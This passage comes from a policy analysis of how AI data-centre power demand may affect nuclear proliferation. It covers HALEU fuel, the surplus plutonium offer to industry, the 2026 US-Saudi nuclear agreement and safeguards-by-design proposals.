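AI's share is probably larger for HALEU, because all four developers of the unbuilt reactors have designs that use it. But interest in HALEU began earlier. In 2020, when no commercial plant in the country could make HALEU, the Department of Energy promised Oklo fuel recovered from an old experimental reactor. Government money is also still important. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had awarded two companies $1.8 billion to build HALEU capacity but had not documented any analysis of whether its actions would be enough to achieve the expansion. Centrus's $5.4 billion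 in customer contracts and commitments for its new capacity includes ordinary reactor fuel as well as HALEU.

### Which kinds of growth matter

Building more reactors of existing types adds little to the risk of proliferation in a country that already has many. Their fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and the plutonium in their used fuel cannot be extracted without a reprocessing plant. Inspectors have more to check, but can use methods they already know.

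HALEU is closer to weapons-grade uranium than ordinary reactor fuel is. To enrich natural uranium to 90 per cent, a plant must remove about 992 of every 1,000 atoms. It has removed about 860 of them at 5 per cent, the top of the range for ordinary fuel, and about 965 at just below 20 per cent, the top of the range for HALEU. A state with an enrichment plant and a stock of HALEU would therefore have a shorter breakout time than one with the same plant and the same amount of uranium-235 in ordinary fuel.

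New enrichment and reprocessing plants matter more for proliferation than new reactors, because they can make weapons material and running them teaches people how to make it. Civil use of plutonium puts material in circulation that can be used in weapons without enrichment. Exporting reactors to a new country is less serious if the supplier also provides the fuel and takes it back, but it still gives the country a nuclear workforce and a reason to ask for its own fuel plants.

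The risk also depends on where a plant is built. A new enrichment plant in Ohio does not give the United States an ability it lacks, so the risk there would come from theft, the spread of the technology, or other countries claiming the right to the same fuel.

### The dispute over HALEU

In June 2024, R. Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel argued in Science that HALEU should be subject to much tighter limits. International rules treat uranium enriched to below 20 per cent as unsuitable for direct use in a weapon. Kemp and his colleagues disputed this for the upper part of the HALEU range. If they are right, the usual argument that a proliferator must first make or obtain HEU or plutonium does not always hold.

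They were most concerned about warning time. If HALEU became a standard fuel without new restrictions, they argued, countries could lawfully produce and stockpile it, and would then be "only days away from a bomb". According to *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), a statement from Lyman's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, they recommended a lower enrichment limit for power reactors, which they thought would have only modest economic consequences for many designs. Failing that, they wanted owners to protect HALEU from theft as strictly as HEU and plutonium. They also asked Congress to have the weapons laboratories review the risk.

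The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in September. It pointed out that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also said that the article ignored the engineering needed to build a weapon, and it considered building one impossible with some types of fuel. It objected to the United States changing an international standard on its own.

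The 60-year record the society cites is reassuring about research reactors, but they use far less fuel than a fleet of power stations would. Two American demonstration plants alone plan to use several tonnes of HALEU. The society's objection to "days away from a bomb" is stronger, because the phrase blurs the difference between breakout time and the time needed to finish a weapon. Its point about types of fuel is also fair, though it might be a better argument for setting different limits for different fuels than for changing nothing.

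People with access to classified work are best placed to judge whether HALEU is as usable as the five claim, and the society deferred to the NNSA. Hruby (2025), the agency's head, replied that January in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*. She neither accepted nor rejected the proposed limit, writing that the risk depends on the reactor, the enrichment level, and the amount and form of the fuel. The NNSA was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report, and she added that such assessments are largely classified.

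Both sides wanted the NNSA to evaluate the risk, so they disagree partly about what to do before the evaluation is finished. Developers are choosing fuels and signing supply contracts now, so waiting until 2030 to announce a lower limit would require them to redesign reactors that they could have designed differently at the start.

NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes how the agency makes some of the government's HALEU by diluting surplus HEU. This reduces the amount of material already suitable for weapons, a benefit that tends to be missing from the dispute over HALEU.

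### Surplus plutonium as reactor fuel

The United States has Cold War plutonium that it no longer needs for defence. It used to dilute this plutonium and bury it in New Mexico. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer the material to industry as fuel.

Nearly 20 tonnes are involved, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department chose five companies for negotiations, which began on 27 May 2026: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. They would have to pay for their own processing plants and submit detailed plans for security and safeguards. The negotiations were still going on in June.

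The plutonium's connection with AI is fairly loose. Oklo has a contract with Meta, and *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* (Wilkins, 2025) notes that OpenAI head Sam Altman backed Oklo and used to chair it. But the government's stated reasons for providing the plutonium are to save disposal costs and increase the fuel supply, and Oklo has ordered high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) for the first phase of its Ohio campus.

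Twenty tonnes of plutonium is 2,500 significant quantities, more than twice what Japan keeps at home. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, asked Trump to cancel the plan because of "serious weapons proliferation concerns", according to Alaska Native News' *Markey Demands Trump Cancel Plan to Give Private Companies Enough Plutonium* (2026). Lyman told the Financial Times that he might worry less if he could trust the government to impose the right standards.

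Plutonium used in a reactor becomes mixed with intensely radioactive waste, which makes it much harder to steal, as supporters can point out. Before it enters the reactor, though, private companies would have to store, move and process it in a far more accessible form, perhaps for years. Diluting and burying plutonium also involves handling it, but does not require a new industry.

The plan could also weaken American efforts to dissuade other countries from separating plutonium. The United States has often made such efforts since 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A country that wants to separate plutonium could cite the American programme. It would still need a reprocessing plant, whereas the American companies would start with plutonium that the government separated decades ago.

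### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

American companies cannot export reactors to a country unless it has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The United States and Saudi Arabia announced one on 22 July 2026, after more than a decade of intermittent talks. Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August.

The U.S.-Saudi civil nuclear agreement would last 30 years. It opens a path to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia at up to 20 per cent, possibly with American technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The two governments would first spend two years studying whether enrichment there makes commercial sense. Two letters on how to carry out the agreement remain classified and may contain more about enrichment.

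The proposed U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Its special safeguards arrangement strengthens monitoring only at sites where the two countries work together. Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites, or to centrifuge research that uses no uranium. A secret programme would be most likely to start in these places.

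Supporters of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal expect it to bring the United States exports and influence. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, says the deal promises the United States a greater say in the kingdom's nuclear development. Washington might have less influence over a Saudi programme that had Russian or Chinese help. Robert Einhorn, in Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026), favours approval with steps to lower the risk. An enrichment plant that Americans built and ran would be easier to monitor than a secret Saudi one, but Saudi staff could learn from it and the kingdom could nationalise it.

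Trump says cooperation also depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. This condition is not in the text of the agreement. In October two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Markey, introduced a resolution to block the agreement. According to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026), on 1 December they expected a vote within days, but the resolution was unlikely to pass. AGSI expects the agreement to come into force later in December. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the next Congress could still make the agreement hard to carry out.

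AI is indirectly linked to this agreement through American policy, but did not cause it, since the talks began long before the data-centre boom. The Department of Energy says the agreement builds on a 2025 presidential order that promotes reactor exports and also encourages nuclear power for AI data centres on government sites. If orders from technology companies help American developers cut their costs, those developers could also become more competitive abroad.

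### Safeguards by design

Developers can reduce some of these risks through safeguards by design, which means working out before construction where inspectors will need cameras, seals and measuring instruments, and leaving room for them. Madden, who evaluates safeguards at the IAEA, says this makes inspection less of a burden for the operator and avoids costly alterations later, and that early planning matters most for novel designs.

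Several reactors in the technology companies' agreements have new features that complicate inspection. In most reactors today, inspectors can count a few hundred large fuel assemblies under clear water. The designs from X-energy and Kairos use very large numbers of small fuel pebbles, which inspectors cannot count in the same way. TerraPower and Oklo plan to cool their reactors with liquid sodium, which is opaque to cameras.

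AI could help developers compare designs. A developer could build a digital twin of the plant, simulate how fuel moves through it, and have software try thousands of instrument arrangements. Cameras are easy to move in a simulation, but adding one to a finished radioactive area may be very expensive. A language model could also check drawings against the IAEA's guidance, which might help a small company with no safeguards specialist.

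This is still mostly a proposal. The National Academies arranged a webinar for October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, to discuss such uses and the risks of relying on AI for them, but nobody appears to have published a trial in which AI made a real plant easier to inspect. Shoman and Honnold's models of a simulated enrichment plant often failed on patterns of loss that they had not been trained on, which is a reason for caution. A digital twin of a reactor that nobody has run could contain mistakes that would be found only once the plant was finished. The developer would also have to protect the results, since a list of weak points in a plant's safeguards would help a state planning to divert material.

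Good reactor design also cannot make up for inspectors' lack of legal access to other sites. If inspectors were not allowed to visit a centrifuge workshop in Saudi Arabia, perfectly placed cameras at a reactor would not show them what happened inside the workshop.

### Whether AI's power needs matter more than its answers

The best argument that AI's electricity demand matters more than chatbots' advice is that it affects the production of nuclear material. Meta's advance payment to Oklo, for example, is helping to expand a plant that enriches uranium. There is also more public evidence for this effect, including contracts with dates and capacities, while nobody has published a measurement of how much a model's answers help a nuclear weapons programme.

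That comparison is somewhat unfair to the argument that models' answers could help a weapons programme. Companies announce power contracts to impress investors, whereas a weapons programme would keep any useful help from a model secret. The large sums also measure investment rather than proliferation. So far, nearly all the well-known deals are in the United States, which already has nuclear weapons, and many involve plants that were already running.

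AI-driven demand for nuclear power could give another state the option of building nuclear weapons only if the new reactors worked, sold abroad and brought HALEU or enrichment technology with them. Safeguards would then have to fail, or the state would have to abandon them openly. This would probably take well over a decade, and governments might have taken some of the same steps without AI. The Saudi agreement and the plutonium programme look most serious for proliferation, but they have the weakest connection to data centres.

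A state that already has nuclear material and facilities could use a better AI model now, so for the next few years the technical help that models give seems the more direct concern in the few countries close to a weapon. AI's demand for power could matter more over a longer period, especially if high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) becomes a standard export fuel before governments settle how to protect it. Governments have more control over this second risk because reactor exports need licences and cooperation agreements, to which they can attach conditions. For example, they could let data centres buy electricity from HALEU reactors at home but require any country that wants to import one to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol.
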